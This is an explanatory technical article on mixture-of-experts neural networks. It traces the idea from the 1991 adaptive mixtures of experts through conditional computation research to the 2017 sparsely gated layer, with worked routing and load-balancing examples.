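# Sparse Networks and Mixture-of-Experts: How an Old Idea About Allocating Compute Became Standard

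## Dense and sparse networks: parameters, compute and routing

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) network is a neural network that holds many sub-networks, the experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. A small component, the router, picks which ones. The rest sit idle, so the network can store much more than it computes with. A network of this kind is sparse, meaning that any one input uses only some of its parameters, whereas a dense model uses all of its parameters on every input. MoE is the best-known form of conditional computation, the wider family of schemes in which the input determines which parts of a network run. (Engineers also speak of sparsity when they set many of a network's weights permanently to zero. Those are pruned weights, a separate technique.)

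Jacobs and colleagues proposed the mixture of experts in 1991. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues made it work in networks of up to 137 billion parameters. By 2021 Google had built it into transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In December 2023 the French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B, a sparse model that anyone could download. In 2025 the mixture of experts became the usual design for new large models.

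The design is standard in the sense that most leading developers now build their new flagship models this way. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists 94 sparse models dated from December 2024 to 1 December 2026, including large ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and Amazon. That list leaves out dense models, but Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* covers both kinds. Among its entries for October and November 2026, the models with hundreds of billions of parameters are sparse, and the dense ones have between 1.7 and 33 billion. "Standard" therefore describes the largest models, and many small ones are still dense. Closed models are harder to count because outsiders depend on what developers disclose, but Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes that model as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer.

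### Parameters, tokens and loss

A parameter is a number inside a network that training adjusts. Nearly all parameters are weights, the entries of the matrices that the network multiplies its inputs by.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a text collection of 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The vocabulary contained 50,257 distinct tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The length of that list is the model's width.

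The model predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, and ln 4, or about 1.39, if it was 1/4. Researchers average the loss over a long text and report either that average, called the cross-entropy loss, or the perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average. Lower values are better for both. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

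Training means running the network over billions or trillions of tokens of text, repeatedly measuring the loss and adjusting the parameters slightly to lower it. Inference means using the finished model, with its parameters fixed. A developer trains a model once and then pays for inference for as long as people use it.

### Why size is expensive in a dense model

Developers want large models because loss falls as size grows. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters, given enough data, reduced the loss by about 5%. A loss of 3.00 would become 2.85, and the perplexity would drop from about 20 to about 17. Because the gain per doubling is modest, a large improvement takes many doublings.

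Each doubling costs arithmetic. In a dense model every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a pass through a model of N parameters takes roughly 2N floating-point operations (FLOPs). Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the loss and costs about twice as much as the forward one. That makes 6N per token in all. (The estimate leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which was small for the 1,024-token texts in that study and grows with the length of the text.)

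Training a dense model of 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes 6 × 10 billion × 200 billion, or 1.2 × 10²², FLOPs. Each additional billion parameters adds 6 billion operations per training token, whether or not the new parameters are useful for that token. Developers usually train larger models on more text as well, and doubling both parameters and tokens quadruples the compute. Shazeer and colleagues gave this "roughly quadratic blow-up" as a reason for trying a different approach.

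Most of the weights sit in one kind of component. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer has two main parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token by itself. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and defined the feed-forward block as two matrices with a simple step between them:

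FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The first matrix, W₁, expands the token's vector from the model's width to a larger hidden size. The max step replaces negative numbers with zero. W₂ then shrinks the result back to the original width, and b₁ and b₂ are small corrections. In the original transformer, the width was 512 and the hidden size 2,048. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still gives four to one as the typical ratio. At that ratio, by the parameter count in Kaplan and colleagues, a layer of width d has about 8d² weights in its feed-forward block and 4d² in attention, so about two thirds of its weights are feed-forward. Many current models use a variant with a third matrix, which changes the totals but not the reasoning.

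The feed-forward block is therefore the obvious place to save compute, and also an easy one. It processes each token independently, so an engineer can send different tokens through different blocks without changing the rest of the layer.

### The router and the layer formula

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward block with several, called experts, and puts a router, which older papers call a gating network, in front of them. Attention usually stays dense.

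The router multiplies a token's vector x by a matrix with one column per expert, which gives each expert a score. In top-k routing, it then keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to minus infinity. A softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the k chosen experts get positive weights that add up to 1 and the others get exactly 0. If four experts have scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2, their weights are 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0.

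The layer's output is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. In the notation of Shazeer and colleagues:

y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and G(x)ᵢ is the weight the router gives it. When G(x)ᵢ is 0, the term is 0 regardless of Eᵢ(x), so the computer doesn't evaluate that expert. All of the compute saving comes from skipping these experts. A softmax over all the scores, without the top-k step, gives every expert a weight above zero, so every expert has to run. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, distinguishes the 1991 design from the modern one on this basis, noting that adding experts to the older design increases compute almost in proportion.

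*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes a single linear projection, one matrix multiplication, as the standard router in modern open-weight MoE models. The router and the experts learn together from the same loss, without labels showing which expert suits which token, and a token trains only the experts that processed it. Without correction, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so MoE systems add some form of load balancing to keep the number of tokens per expert roughly equal.

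Experts are less specialized than their name suggests. Raschka points out that training does not necessarily produce one expert for math and another for grammar. Routing patterns overlap and can differ from layer to layer.

### One layer, counted

A dense feed-forward block of width 4,096 and hidden size 16,384 has two matrices, which together hold 2 × 4,096 × 16,384 weights, or about 134 million. The block applies all of them to every token.

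A sparse version replaces the dense layer with eight experts of hidden size 8,192, half the original, and runs two per token. Each expert holds about 67 million weights, so the layer stores about 537 million and each token uses about 134 million. The sparse layer stores four times as many weights as the dense one, but its experts do the same amount of arithmetic per token. The router needs 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 weights, one for every 4,096 expert weights that a token uses.

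Two running experts use the same compute as the dense block they replace only if each is half its size. Raschka cautions that eight experts of the original size, with two running, use twice as much. The table compares that version with the equal-compute one and with a layer of 64 half-size experts.

| Feed-forward part of the layer | Weights stored | Weights used per token | Router weights |
|---|---|---|---|
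| Dense block, hidden size 16,384 | 134 million | 134 million | none |
| 8 experts of hidden size 8,192, 2 run | 537 million | 134 million | 32,768 |
| 8 experts of hidden size 16,384, 2 run | 1,074 million | 268 million | 32,768 |
| 64 experts of hidden size 8,192, 2 run | 4,295 million | 134 million | 262,144 |

With 64 experts, the layer stores 32 times as many parameters as the dense block, but the experts use the same amount of compute as before. The only added compute comes from the router, which is larger but still tiny.

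The ratio shrinks when the rest of the model is counted. At this width, attention adds about 67 million weights to the layer, and every token uses them. The dense layer then has 201 million weights. The layer with eight half-size experts stores 604 million and uses 201 million per token, so it is three times the size of the dense layer, not four times.

Developers therefore publish two sizes for a sparse model: total parameters, which are all those the model stores, and active parameters, which are those it uses on one token. The active parameters include the selected experts and the parts of the model that always run. A name such as 235B-A22B gives both sizes, 235 billion total and about 22 billion active. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, or 5.5%. Raschka explains that the router in each MoE layer selects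 eight of 256 experts for each token, and a ninth, shared expert runs for every token. Half of the 94 sparse models in his list use 5.5% of their parameters or less.

The active parameter count is a decent guide to compute. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, estimate the training compute of an MoE model as 6 × active parameters × tokens, which is the dense formula with active parameters in place of the total. But the count can mislead badly in small models. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) describes a model with 297 million total parameters and 108 million active ones. About 82 million of the active parameters belong to two vocabulary tables, one that converts tokens to vectors at the start and one that converts vectors to predictions at the end. The first table has some 41 million parameters, but each token reads only one row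 of it, so more than a third of the model's active parameters do almost no arithmetic. The count also leaves out the memory that idle experts occupy and the time spent moving tokens between chips, both of which strongly influenced developers' decisions.

### What top-k routing allocates

Abnar and colleagues describe a model's capacity as having two dimensions, the number of parameters and the compute per example. In a dense transformer the two rise together, so for years researchers could use the parameter count as a stand-in for both. With top-k routing, a designer can change them separately, adding experts to increase the number of parameters or raising k to increase the compute per example.

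A standard MoE layer varies which parameters each token uses but gives every token the same amount of compute. In the eight-expert layer above, the router chooses two experts for each token, with 134 million weights in total, and the designer fixed that number of experts before training. The "America" that follows "the United States of" therefore gets as much computation as a token at the crucial step of a proof. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) treats this fixed budget, the same "regardless of predictive difficulty", as a limitation of the standard method, and other researchers have also built schemes in which compute varies by token.

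Stored parameters and compute are not interchangeable, either. Abnar and colleagues compared models of different sparsity that had reached the same loss in training. On tests of language understanding, commonsense reasoning and world knowledge, the loss predicted the score regardless of sparsity, but on reading comprehension the sparser models did worse. These results suggest that a sparse layer should not be treated as equivalent to a dense layer with the same number of weights. The researchers suspected that the sparser models' lower compute per token caused the gap, but they had not confirmed it.

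## Experts and conditional computation before 2017

The sparse layer combines two ideas that researchers first pursued for different reasons. The mixture of experts dates from 1991, and its inventors wanted networks to learn better, not to reduce the compute they used. The argument for saving compute by leaving parts of a network idle was made mostly from 2013 on. By 2016 only a few researchers had tried to combine the two ideas, and none had reported a large practical gain.

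### Why the first experts competed

When a single network learns several subtasks, the weight changes that help with one can undo what it learned about another. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, called this interference and blamed it for slow learning and poor generalization. They proposed using several small experts, with a router that assigns each training case to one or a few of them. If the output is wrong, only the weights of those experts and the router change.

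Hampshire and Waibel had built a system of this kind in 1989, for subtasks that the designer had separated beforehand. Jacobs and colleagues wanted training to find the division, and they saw an obstacle in the way earlier systems measured error. Those systems first blended the experts' outputs and then compared the blend with the right answer:

E = ‖d − Σᵢ pᵢoᵢ‖²

Here d is the desired output, oᵢ is the output of expert i, pᵢ is the router's weight for that expert, and the bars stand for distance. The formula worked for Hampshire and Waibel because they trained each expert separately on its own subtask, but it causes problems when the experts learn together.

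Suppose the right answer is 10 and two experts with equal weights output 8 and 14. The blend is 11, which is too high, so training lowers both outputs. The first expert was already too low, but it moves further from the answer to compensate for the second. Hinton draws the same situation in his lecture notes *Mixtures of Experts* to explain why averaging is bad. If each output drops by 1, to 7 and 13, the blend is 10, so the error is zero and learning stops, although both experts are wrong by 3. Each expert has learned to cancel the other's mistakes, so when one changes, the other has to adjust. Jacobs and colleagues observed that this coupling tends to produce solutions in which many experts work on every case.

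Their alternative treats the router's weights as probabilities. The system imagines picking a single expert at random, and the error is the average over those picks:

E = Σᵢ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖²

Now every expert has to produce the whole answer. In the example, training raises the 8 and lowers the 14, whatever the blend is. Training also adjusts the router, raising the weight of any expert whose squared error on the case is below the weighted average and lowering the weight of any expert above it. The squared errors are 4 and 16 and their average is 10, so the first expert gains weight on cases like this one.

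That adjustment makes the competing experts specialize. An expert that happens to do slightly better on one kind of case gets more weight on those cases. The weight also scales how much the expert learns from a case, so the expert improves fastest on the cases it already handles best and gradually stops learning from the rest.

Jacobs and colleagues used a third formula in their experiments, because the second has a flaw early in training. It changes each output in proportion to pᵢ(d − oᵢ). When all the weights are still equal, the expert furthest from the answer therefore changes most, and the best one changes least. The replacement is

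E = −log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²)

This is the negative log probability of the right answer, if each expert's output is the center of a bell curve and the router's weights give the odds of each curve. Under this formula the change in an expert's output is proportional to hᵢ(d − oᵢ), where

hᵢ = pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−½‖d − oⱼ‖²)

The factor hᵢ is expert i's share of the credit for the case, calculated after the answer is known. In the example, the shares are 0.998 and 0.002. The table gives the direction and relative size of the change each formula produces.

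| Error formula | Expert at 8 (answer is 10) | Expert at 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the blend | −1, away from the answer | −1 |
| Average of separate errors | +2 | −4 |
| Negative log probability | +2.0 | −0.01 |

Under the third formula the better expert learns the case, and the other is nearly free to learn something else.

### Four vowels and some idle experts

Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on recordings of four vowels spoken by 75 men, women and children. The input for each recording was two numbers, the first and second formants, which are resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. The four vowels form two overlapping pairs. Each expert could only draw one straight line through the plane of the two formants. The researchers compared the mixtures with ordinary networks that had a single hidden layer and roughly as many parameters. All the models trained on 50 speakers until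 they reached the same average error, and were then tested on the other 25. The researchers ran each model 25 times.

| Model | Test accuracy | Average passes through the training data | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 experts | 90% | 1,124 | 23 |
| 8 experts | 90% | 1,083 | 12 |
| Ordinary network, 6 hidden units | 90% | 2,209 | 83 |
| Ordinary network, 12 hidden units | 90% | 2,435 | 124 |

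The mixtures learned in about half as many passes through the training data as the ordinary networks, but were no more accurate. To keep the comparison simple, the researchers used plain gradient descent, without momentum or other ways to speed it up, so the result doesn't show how a mixture would have compared with a well-tuned ordinary network.

The saving came entirely from faster learning. The diagram of the system includes a switch that picks one expert, and a computer could in principle have run only that one. In the experiment, however, every expert ran on every case, because the answer was a weighted average over all the experts and the training formula needs every expert's output.

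In every run, with four experts or with eight, all but two or three ended with a weight of practically zero on all cases. This was reasonable for the task, since two or three straight lines are enough to separate the vowels. But in a model designed to store a great deal in its experts, the same tendency wastes memory on experts that the router doesn't use.

At the time, researchers saw it as an advantage that some experts fell out of use. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) tested mixtures on a harder version of the problem, with ten vowels from the same 75 speakers. A mixture given only the formants misclassified 15.1% of the recordings from new speakers, against 23.3% for a single network. When the input also included the speaker's range of formants and whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child, the error rates were 6.2% and 16.1%.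 The second gap is partly due to training in stages, which was easy with separate experts and hard to reproduce in one network. One of the mixtures began with almost 3,600 parameters, and the single network it was compared with began with about 1,200. Nowlan and Hinton attributed the good generalization partly to experts falling out of use, which often left fewer than half of the original parameters active.

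They also found that the trained router nearly always gave one expert a weight close to 1. Skipping the other experts would have changed the answers very little, but it wouldn't have saved much computation in networks this small, and the paper focused on error rates.

The interest in dividing up tasks is clearest in Jacobs and Jordan's *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, from the same conference. A simulated retina showed one of nine objects in one of nine places, and a system with three experts of different sizes had to report either what the object was or where it was. The "where" task needs only a single-layer network, and in every simulation the single-layer expert learned it while a larger expert learned "what". The router's input helped by indicating which of the two tasks to perform. In a second test, six experts learned to move a simulated robot arm carrying various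 payloads. They learned faster than a single network did, and different experts handled light, medium and heavy loads.

### Trees of experts

Jordan and Jacobs (1991) then nested the mixtures in *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, splitting the inputs into regions and splitting those regions again. Their better-known *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (1994) uses a tree with a router at each fork and a linear expert at each leaf. The splits are soft, so an input near a boundary draws on the experts on both sides.

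The paper also replaced gradient descent with expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical method for problems with missing information. Here the missing information is which expert should handle each case. If that were known, fitting each expert would be an ordinary regression. EM alternates between estimating each expert's share of the credit for each case, using the tree's version of hᵢ, and refitting every expert and router with those shares as weights.

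In a 1993 report of the same work, Jordan and Jacobs tested the tree on a simulated robot arm with four joints. The task was to predict the joints' four accelerations from twelve numbers (their positions, velocities and torques). The tree had 16 experts and 15 routers, and they compared it with an ordinary network that had 60 hidden units and about as many parameters. They measured error relative to a system that always predicts the average, which scores 1.0.

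| Method | Relative error | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, updated after each full pass | 0.09 | 5,500 |
| Tree with EM, updated after each full pass | 0.10 | 35 |
| Ordinary network, updated after each example | 0.08 | 63 |
| Tree with EM-style updates after each example | 0.12 | 2 |
| Tree with gradient descent, updated after each example | 0.15 | 104 |

The first two rows show a striking difference in training speed, and half of the ordinary network's ten runs in that setting never reached a reasonable error. The other rows weaken the case for the tree. Updating the ordinary network after each example cut its training from 5,500 passes to 63, and its error was then a third lower than that of the tree trained the same way. Each pass also takes more computation with EM, which solves a regression for every expert and router. The last row suggests that the speed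 came more from the fitting method than from the architecture, since with gradient descent the tree was slower and less accurate than the ordinary network. The fast method relied on linear experts. Jordan and Jacobs noted that multilayer networks could replace them, but only by giving up the efficient fitting and the proof that it converges. Deep learning later used multilayer networks and gradient descent, so this speed advantage didn't carry over.

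A tree of this kind still evaluates every branch for every input, even though only a few paths through a large tree have a high probability at any one time. In *Constructive Algorithms for Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts* (1995), Waterhouse and Robinson introduced a form of conditional computation that ignored every branch whose probability fell below a threshold. On a standard toy problem, telling apart the points of two interlocking spirals, this cut the processor time for a tree eight levels deep from over 4,000 seconds to 155, a speedup of about 26 times. But with a strict threshold, some branches received too few examples to learn reliable parameters, and training could become unstable.

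For about two decades after 1991, most research on mixtures of experts treated the mixture as the entire model. Shazeer and colleagues list versions whose experts were support vector machines or Gaussian processes, both standard statistical learning methods, and others with infinitely many experts or with experts added one after another. In all of these, a designer chose experts for a problem, the router received the raw input, and the mixture's output was the final answer. None of this work used the mixture as a component of a larger network, as every current language model with experts does.

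### The case for leaving parts of a network idle

By 2013 deep networks were outperforming other methods in speech and image recognition, but they needed more and more computation, because a dense network's computation grows with its size. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) argued that conditional computation could let developers train much larger models with the same amount of computation.

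Instead of the 1991 router, they envisioned a set of gates, each either open or shut, that would control large chunks of the network. Most gates would be shut for any given input. Because the gates act independently, 20 of them allow 2²⁰, or about a million, configurations, whereas a router that picks one of 20 experts has only 20 choices. As with a router's weights, a gate's output must be exactly zero for the computer to skip the chunk it controls.

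In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons* (2013), an earlier version of the work, Yoshua Bengio had already pointed out that hard zeros would be convenient for conditional computation. However, units that produce them are hard to train.

### Why a yes-or-no choice is hard to train

Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how the loss would change if that parameter changed very slightly. Suppose a gate opens whenever its score is above zero. Raising the score from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the gate open and the output and loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The same is true at every other score except zero, where the output jumps and the gradient is infinite. The training procedure can't use either value to determine whether to raise or lower the score.

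The 1991 mixture avoids this because its router never makes a hard choice. Hinton explains in his notes that softmax weights turn a discrete decision into a continuous one, in which small changes to the router produce small changes in the expected result. This makes a soft router easy to train, but it saves no compute because every expert has to run. Hard gates do save compute, but they provide no useful gradient for training.

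Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors compared several ways around the problem, most of which start by making the gate random. The gate opens with probability p, a smooth function of its score a. Any single outcome is still all or nothing, but the average loss now varies smoothly with the score. If the loss is L₁ with the gate open and L₀ with it shut, the gradient of the average loss is

p(1 − p)(L₁ − L₀)

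Computing the gradient for a gate directly means running the network with the gate on and again with it off. With 20 gates there are about a million combinations to average over, so the gradient needs to be estimated from a single run.

One estimate comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its random actions. The method is called REINFORCE. If h is 1 for an open gate and 0 for a shut one, and L is the loss that the run produced, the estimate is

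(h − p)L

Bengio, Léonard and Courville proved that this gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but individual estimates can point the wrong way. Suppose the gate opens with probability p = 0.5, and the loss is L₁ = 1 when it opens and L₀ = 3 when it stays shut. The true gradient is 0.25 × (1 − 3) = −0.5, so opening the gate more often would reduce the loss. The estimate is 0.5 × 1 = +0.5 when the gate opens and −0.5 × 3 = −1.5 when it stays shut. These average to −0.5, but the estimate has the wrong sign whenever the gate opens, which is half the time.

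Subtracting a baseline from the loss helps. With a baseline of 2, both outcomes give an estimate of exactly −0.5. This exact match depends on having one gate and knowing the right baseline. In a network with many gates, all share one loss, so each gate's estimate also varies with the random choices of the others. This adds noise, and training needs more examples to average it out.

The other well-known remedy is the straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the hard 0 or 1, and the backward pass uses the gradient with respect to the gate's output, unchanged, as the gradient with respect to the score. In the example, if the loss falls along a straight line from 3 to 1 as the gate opens, this gives −2 every time, which has the right sign but is four times the right size. The method is simple and much less noisy, but the paper's abstract calls it heuristic, and the copied gradient is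 not guaranteed to be correct. It can also use extra compute during training, because finding out how the loss would respond to opening a shut gate requires running the chunk that the gate was supposed to skip.

A third option kept an ordinary gradient by letting the gate's output vary. The unit adds random noise to its score, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is negative. Gradients flow whenever the unit is on, and the noise occasionally switches on a unit that is usually off. The researchers foresaw a version of the idle-expert problem. A unit that is off nearly all the time has few chances to learn to turn on again, and active units can still fall into the same state. They suggested monitoring how often each unit is on and raising its bias, a constant added to its score, whenever that share falls too low.

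In 2013, Bengio, Léonard and Courville tested several ways of estimating gradients through stochastic gates that turn parts of a network off. They used a small-scale version of conditional computation to check that such gates could be trained. Whether a large network would benefit remained an open question.

### Mixtures inside a deep network

In *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013), Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever, a group at Google, returned to the soft router but stacked two mixtures in one network, each with its own router. The second router worked from the first mixture's output, so every input used a combination of experts from both layers. With four experts in each layer, eight experts give 16 combinations.

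Unless corrected, the experts that did best on the first few training examples received more weight, learned more because of it, and received still more weight, until they crowded out the rest. Nowlan and Hinton had treated this kind of self-reinforcement as a benefit, but Eigen and colleagues treated it as a fault and added a rule to stop it, an early form of load balancing. They kept a running total of the weight each expert had received. If an expert's total exceeded the layer's average by more than a set margin, the system set its weight to zero for the current example and divided the weight among the others. Once training had settled, they removed the rule and trained a little longer.

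The first test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with each image shifted at random by up to four pixels in each direction. The researchers compared the stacked mixture with three alternatives: a model with a single expert in the second layer, a model whose second layer used the outputs of all its experts side by side, and a dense network with the same total number of parameters. The table gives the percentage of test digits each model misclassified.

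| Hidden units per expert, first and second layer | Single second-layer expert | Stacked mixture | All second-layer experts side by side | Dense network, same parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 100 and 20 | 1.58 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| 100 and 20, smaller second router | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| 50 and 20 | 1.63 | 1.77 | 1.50 | 1.67 |

The mixture beat the dense network in one row of four, by a hundredth of a percentage point. In two rows it also lost to the model with only one expert in its second layer. Eigen and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Their second test used about a million short samples of speech, and the model had to match each one to one of 40 speech sounds. The mixture had a lower error rate than the single-expert version on the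 training data (42% against 47%), but both had an error rate of 55% on the test data.

The experts' specialization was more encouraging. In the digit test, the first router sorted images only by the digit's position, and the second only by which digit it was. Jacobs and Jordan had obtained the same "what" and "where" division, but here no input specified the task. The network used all 16 combinations of experts.

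Nearly matching a dense network of the same size is roughly what conditional computation needs, even though these results look weak as a comparison between architectures. If a mixture can match that network while running only a few of its experts, it saves the computation the other experts would have required. The 2013 system did not yet save this computation. Eigen and colleagues wrote that it still mixed the outputs of all the experts, and that keeping only the top few was necessary to reach their goal.

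### Learning which blocks to drop

Researchers at McGill University instead kept the hard gates. In *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models*, Emmanuel Bengio, Bacon and colleagues (2015) divided a network's layers into blocks of units and used reinforcement learning to train a policy for dropping blocks. According to *Conditional Information Gain Networks* (2018), the previous layer's activations set a probability for each block, and a random draw with that probability turns the block on or off. The researchers used REINFORCE to estimate the gradient for training the policy.

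Rewarding a policy only for accuracy does little to make it drop blocks, so the researchers added three terms to the loss, by Shazeer and colleagues' count. One controlled how many blocks ran on each example, and another controlled how often each block ran on average across a batch. The third encouraged the gates to vary, since always dropping the same blocks just produces a smaller network. The designer also has to tune the relative weights of these terms.

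Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues reported that their networks, which were of ordinary size, ran faster without losing accuracy. They did not test the larger promise from 2013, that a developer could make a model many times bigger with the same amount of computation. Their method also had limits as networks grew deeper. The later paper *BlockDrop* (2017) explains that policies that decide again after every layer add an overhead that becomes large with hundreds or thousands of layers. Its system for skipping parts of image-recognition networks therefore made one decision about the whole network at the start.

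Other proposals from these years combined the same ideas. In 2014, Cho and Bengio proposed using a weight matrix that changed with the input. Shazeer and colleagues compare this to a mixture in which each expert is a single matrix.

### The evidence in 2016

In 2016, the argument for conditional computation was good but had little evidence behind it. Shazeer and colleagues judged that no one had yet shown a massive improvement in capacity, training time or quality, and they blamed a mix of hardware, algorithms and small datasets. They had a reason to be severe because they were introducing a rival method, but the results in the earlier papers support their judgment. Waterhouse and Robinson reported the clearest speedup, but on a toy problem, and the stacked mixture performed about as well as a dense network while running all of its experts.

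The tests researchers chose were unlikely to show a large gain. Shazeer and colleagues report that work on conditional computation had used image datasets of at most 600,000 images. The speech dataset in Eigen and colleagues' paper was somewhat larger, at about a million samples. Extra parameters help when there is more to learn than a smaller model can hold. On the shifted digits, the largest dense network in the 2013 comparison misread 0.60% of its training images and 1.30% of the test images, so it already had more capacity than it could use well. Making such a network ten times larger without adding computation would have gained very little.

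Mixtures of experts still lacked a router that gradient descent could train and that ran only a few experts. Collobert and two co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, had published a method for hard mixtures in 2003, and Eigen and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that they might adapt it. The method worked for a single layer, and Eigen and colleagues left the extension to deep networks for later.

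## The sparsely gated layer of 2017

At the start of 2017, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the router that earlier work had lacked. It chose a few experts from a pool of up to 131,072 and was trained by gradient descent together with the rest of the network. The team, most of it at Google Brain, included Geoffrey Hinton, who had co-written the 1991 paper. They began by listing five reasons why conditional computation had not yet produced the expected gains.

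### Five obstacles

Graphics processors (GPUs), which train most neural networks, are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, so a scheme that decides separately whether to switch on each unit wastes most of that speed. Most earlier researchers had recognized this and switched large chunks of a network on or off together. The 2017 layer likewise switches whole experts on or off.

GPUs also need large batches. A chip has to load an expert's weights before it can use them, and the loading time per example is low only if many examples use the same loaded weights. When each expert processes only some of the examples, its batch shrinks. The network between GPUs is another bottleneck. A cluster's computing power may be thousands of times greater than its network capacity, so a design that sends data between chips has to do a lot of arithmetic on every number it sends.

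Extra loss terms, like the three that Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues used, can affect both the model's quality and the balance of work within it. Top-k routing makes one of those three unnecessary, because k fixes how many experts run. The last obstacle was that earlier work used small image datasets, so the team used text instead, up to 100 billion words of it.

Transformers did not exist yet. The language models in the paper had two layers of long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design that processes text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The expert layer sat between them. At every position in the text, it received a vector from the lower LSTM layer and picked experts to process it. Each expert was a small feed-forward block, with about a million weights in the models that used less compute.

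### Noisy top-k gating

The router first computes a score for each expert, as in the modern layer. It then adds random noise:

H(x)ᵢ = sᵢ + εᵢσᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score of expert i, εᵢ is a fresh random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σᵢ sets the size of the noise. A second trainable matrix produces σᵢ from the same input, so the router learns how much noise to use for each expert. Top-k selection and the softmax then use the noisy scores.

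Suppose four experts have scores 2.0, 1.2, 1.0 and −1.0, every σ is 0.5, and k is 2. If the random draws are −0.2, −0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, the noisy scores are 1.9, 1.0, 1.3 and −0.95. The first and third experts run, with weights of 0.65 and 0.35. Without the noise, the second expert would have run in place of the third.

The weights of the chosen experts vary smoothly with their scores, so the router can learn by ordinary backpropagation, without the noisy gradient estimates of REINFORCE. If the third expert's output is more useful for this word than the first's, raising its weight lowers the loss, so training raises its score. The output still jumps whenever a small change in the scores swaps one expert for another. Shazeer and colleagues called these jumps "theoretically scary" but had seen no problems from them in practice.

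This version of the router needs k to be at least 2. If it keeps only one expert, the softmax of that expert's score is always 1, so the router can't learn from the output. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) recall the 2017 conjecture that a router had to compare at least two experts to learn, which their own model contradicted.

### Why favored experts keep winning

Without intervention, the router gave large weights to the same few experts every time, a problem engineers now call router collapse. Eigen and colleagues had seen the same self-reinforcing loop in their stacked mixture, where every expert still ran on every example. Top-k routing makes the loop worse because an expert that isn't selected for an example learns nothing from it.

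Eigen and colleagues had used a hard rule against it. Shazeer and colleagues added two penalties to the loss instead. The importance of an expert is the sum of the weights that the router gives it over a batch, and the importance loss is

w × (standard deviation of importance / mean importance)²

where w is a constant that the designer sets. If four experts each have an importance of 10, the ratio is 0 and so is the loss. If one has 40 and the others have none, the squared ratio is 3.

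Experts with equal importance can still do unequal amounts of work. An expert that receives 100 words with a weight of 0.8 each has the same importance as one that receives 400 words with a weight of 0.2 each, but the second does four times as much computing and needs more memory. The load loss therefore applies the same formula to the number of examples each expert receives.

That number is a whole-number count, which has no useful gradient. The noise makes a smooth estimate possible. For each example, the system calculates the probability that an expert would make the top k if its own noise were drawn again while the other experts' noisy scores stayed the same. In the case above, the second expert has a score of 1.2 and would have to beat 1.3, the second-highest noisy score among the other experts. With noise of size 0.5, the chance is about 42%. The expert did not run, but the example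 adds 0.42 to its estimated load, and that fraction changes smoothly with the expert's score. Adding up the fractions over a batch gives an estimate of the load that gradient descent can use.

The penalties take some time to work, and an overloaded expert could exhaust a GPU's memory before then. The team therefore set both router matrices to zero at the start of training, so that all the scores start out equal and the choice of experts depends only on the noise.

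To measure the effect of the penalties, they trained a model with 256 experts under different settings.

| Weight of importance loss | Weight of load loss | Test perplexity | Load of busiest expert, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.8 | 17.80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 35.6 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 35.7 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 35.6 | 1.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 35.7 | 1.37 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 35.7 | 1.07 |

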